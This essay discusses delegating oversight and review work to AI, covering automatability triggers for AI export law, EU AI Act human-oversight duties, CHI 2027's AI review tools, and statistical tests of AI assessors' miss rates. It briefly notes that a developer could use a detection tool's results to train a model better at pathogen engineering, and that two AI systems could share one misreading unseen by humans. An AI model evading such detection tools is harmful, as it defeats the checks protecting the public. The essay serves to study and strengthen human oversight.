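O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a law takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify which models the law covers. The system would need a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of at most 1% each, cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, and produce a summary that people can easily interpret. All the figures are placeholders.

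A trigger like this protects small companies from rules they can't afford. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it could also leave a dangerous model unregulated because nobody has built a good enough tool to detect it. They add that a malicious developer could use such a tool's results to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

They also suggest rewarding companies that properly use approved compliance tools, for instance with fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law. Companies that mislead the tool would lose this protection. But the rewards would also give companies less reason to look for faults that the tool doesn't detect. If inspectors also visit these companies less often, the tool could keep missing the same faults for a long time.

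In the fullest version, a company's AI asks a regulator's AI for guidance and gets an answer almost at once, and no human regulator reads the company's information unless a dispute arises. This would save a lot of time and protect trade secrets. But if both systems misread a rule in the same way, there might never be a dispute to prompt human review. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that many governance tasks should be left to humans alone.

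A more general argument for delegation comes from comparing AI with human oversight as it actually works. The FRC takes this approach to audit tools, accepting some errors in return for a lower overall risk. If an AI assessor misses fewer dangerous faults than people do, an organisation that insists on human assessors lets more of those faults through, and somebody may get hurt.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

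There are still reasons to keep people in charge even when an AI is more accurate. Others can question, dismiss or sue an official who makes a bad decision, but they can't hold a model responsible in these ways. People also have more reason to accept a decision they dislike if they had a say in it and can challenge it. And some decisions, such as how much biological risk to accept, have no correct answer, so an AI can't be more accurate about them.

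Human sign-off doesn't guarantee any of this. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) answers the question of who is responsible when an AI review is wrong or harmful by stating that people make all the decisions and senior committee members must remove harmful content. This makes clear who handles harmful content, but it leaves people responsible for decisions based on errors they may have had no practical way to notice.

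A UK parliamentary committee made a similar point about automated decisions in September 2026. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee found that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to "meaningful human involvement or intervention". The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

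These arguments support human control of standards and final decisions more strongly than a human reading of every item. A minister can be accountable for a department without reading every file, provided the minister can find out how well the department is working and can change it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews performance over many cases and has the system redesigned or retrained. An organisation that gives up real-time oversight for most items needs much better systemic oversight, which requires reliable figures on how often the AI is wrong.

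### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Providers must design and supply these systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still did worse when their LLM's advice contained errors.

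Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the EU AI Act shortly before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices and machinery.

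The September 2026 accord between the United States and six AI companies contains no equivalent duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its subjects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

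Neither the Act nor the accord seems to restrict how auditors use AI. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, and Annex III does not list auditing AI models as a high-risk use. News reports on the accord mention no limit on auditors' tools. An outside auditor could therefore have an LLM do most of the reading, perhaps even one made by the company under audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, though Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements. As a simple first step, every audit report could state which judgements came from an AI, which model made them, and how the auditor checked them.

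### How CHI 2027 divides the work

CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers, received 6,730 complete submissions for 2026 and has published unusually detailed rules for using AI in paper review. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states that no AI system decides whether a paper is accepted or rejected. The organisers also recognise that having a "human in the loop" is not enough of a safeguard. They want to make clear what each tool produces, who sees the output, what those people should do with it, and what happens when they disagree with it.

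Under CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process*, associate chairs manage about 15 papers each, and subcommunity chairs oversee 10 to 15 associate chairs.

| Task | What the tool does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Reports missing information | Authors fix it |
| Choice of reviewers | Suggests three candidates | The associate chair accepts them or finds others |
| Rejection without review, for example for missing content or a wrong format | Flags possible cases | Chairs check each flagged paper and decide |
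| Early rejection of papers with no realistic chance | Would have scored each paper against a rubric, but CHI 2027 is not using it | The associate chair decides, and two more senior chairs confirm |
| Full review | None described | Reviewers write reports, and the associate chair leads the discussion and recommends an outcome |

The tool that flags papers for rejection without review is a good example of safe screening. If it wrongly flags a paper, a chair can correct the mistake. If it misses a paper that breaks the rules, the paper goes on to people who can still reject it. The AI screen at Agents4Science lacked this protection because no expert saw the papers it turned down.

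The rubric tool was riskier because it would have assessed the research itself, including its originality and importance. The associate chair would have read the paper together with the AI's assessment, so might not have formed an independent view. Two more chairs had to confirm a rejection, but that is a weaker safeguard if they start from the same assessment. On 27 August, Echtler (2026) publicly asked the organisers to publish the rubric or prompt and name the LLM. Two days later, Cox and colleagues listed the tool as not used in CHI 2027 peer review.

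Cox and colleagues also argue that people and automated systems fail in different ways. They mention that an AI-detection company found invented references that human reviewers had missed in NeurIPS and ICLR papers. This supports using AI for narrow checks like these, but it isn't much evidence about whether AI can judge a paper's importance. The organisers plan to report on the tools after the conference, and their report will be more useful if it includes papers that the tools failed to flag.

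### A procedure for handing work over

CHI's rules determine who decides, but an organisation also has to find out whether the AI is good enough and whether its own staff can still judge that. Five measures would help.

| Measure | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People judge a random sample before seeing the AI's verdict | Many hours of expert time | Fairly good: it helped trainee teachers resist misleading advice, though a trial with doctors found no overall benefit |
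| Planted errors | Experts have to create faults and check that they are realistic | Good for comparing assessors, weaker for predicting how many natural faults they miss |
| AI assessors from different makers | Low fees, but more false alarms to check | Limited: their errors overlap heavily |
| Regular practice without AI | Slower work | Suggestive: studies of skill loss conflict, and none tested reviewers |
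| Appeal to a person | Staff time, including for weak appeals | Well established in law, with little experimental evidence for AI review |

Suppose a conference with 10,000 papers wants an AI system to look for serious errors. The conference could first pick 200 at random and have experts review them without AI. A second expert would settle any disagreement between the first expert and the AI. At five hours per paper, the first reviews alone would take 1,000 hours. ICML's experience suggests that a ban won't keep LLMs out of these reviews, so the conference might have to pay a small group of reviewers to work under supervision.

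The sample can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it measures the miss rate poorly. If 10% of papers contain a serious error, the sample has only about 20 flawed papers. Even if the AI catches all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

Planted errors give a more precise figure for less work. If an assessor misses a share *m* of faults, and its misses are independent, its chance of finding all *n* planted faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

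*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 60 faults, *m* is 4.9%, so an assessor that finds all 60 has a miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If it misses one, the limit rises to about 8%.

This test is hard to pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool missed about 10% of known errors, and an assessor with that miss rate would find all 60 faults only about once in 550 attempts. Even an assessor that misses 2% would fail 70% of the time. A conference might therefore do better to give the same faults to human reviewers and check whether the AI misses fewer. The test also needs to include sound papers, to measure false alarms.

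The 5% limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. If the 60 faults are split evenly among five kinds, with 12 of each, catching them all shows only that the miss rate for each kind is below about 22%. Stricter limits need far more test cases. To confirm the 1% miss rate in O'Keefe and Frazier's example, a tester would need 299 models that the law covers, and the tool would have to identify every one. There may never be that many models that can help an untrained person engineer a pathogen, so the tester would probably have to build artificial ones.

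If the conference adds a second AI assessor from another company, it should have a person check every fault that either assessor reports, rather than rely on the two agreeing that a paper is sound.

If the conference rotates its reviewers through the 200 sampled papers, they also get their practice without AI, at no extra expert time. Nobody has established how much practice is enough.

An author who disputes an AI's finding should be able to appeal to a person with the time to read the paper and the power to overturn the finding. Appeals will correct some false alarms but hardly any missed errors. Publishing the assessments where confidentiality allows would let outsiders report these, as they did with Deloitte's report.

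The conference should also decide in advance what result would make it take the work back, since taking it back will be harder once everyone depends on the system. It should repeat the planted-error test whenever the model changes, because a new version may miss different faults. If a new version arrives every ten weeks and each test uses 60 fresh faults, experts will need to prepare about 300 faults a year.
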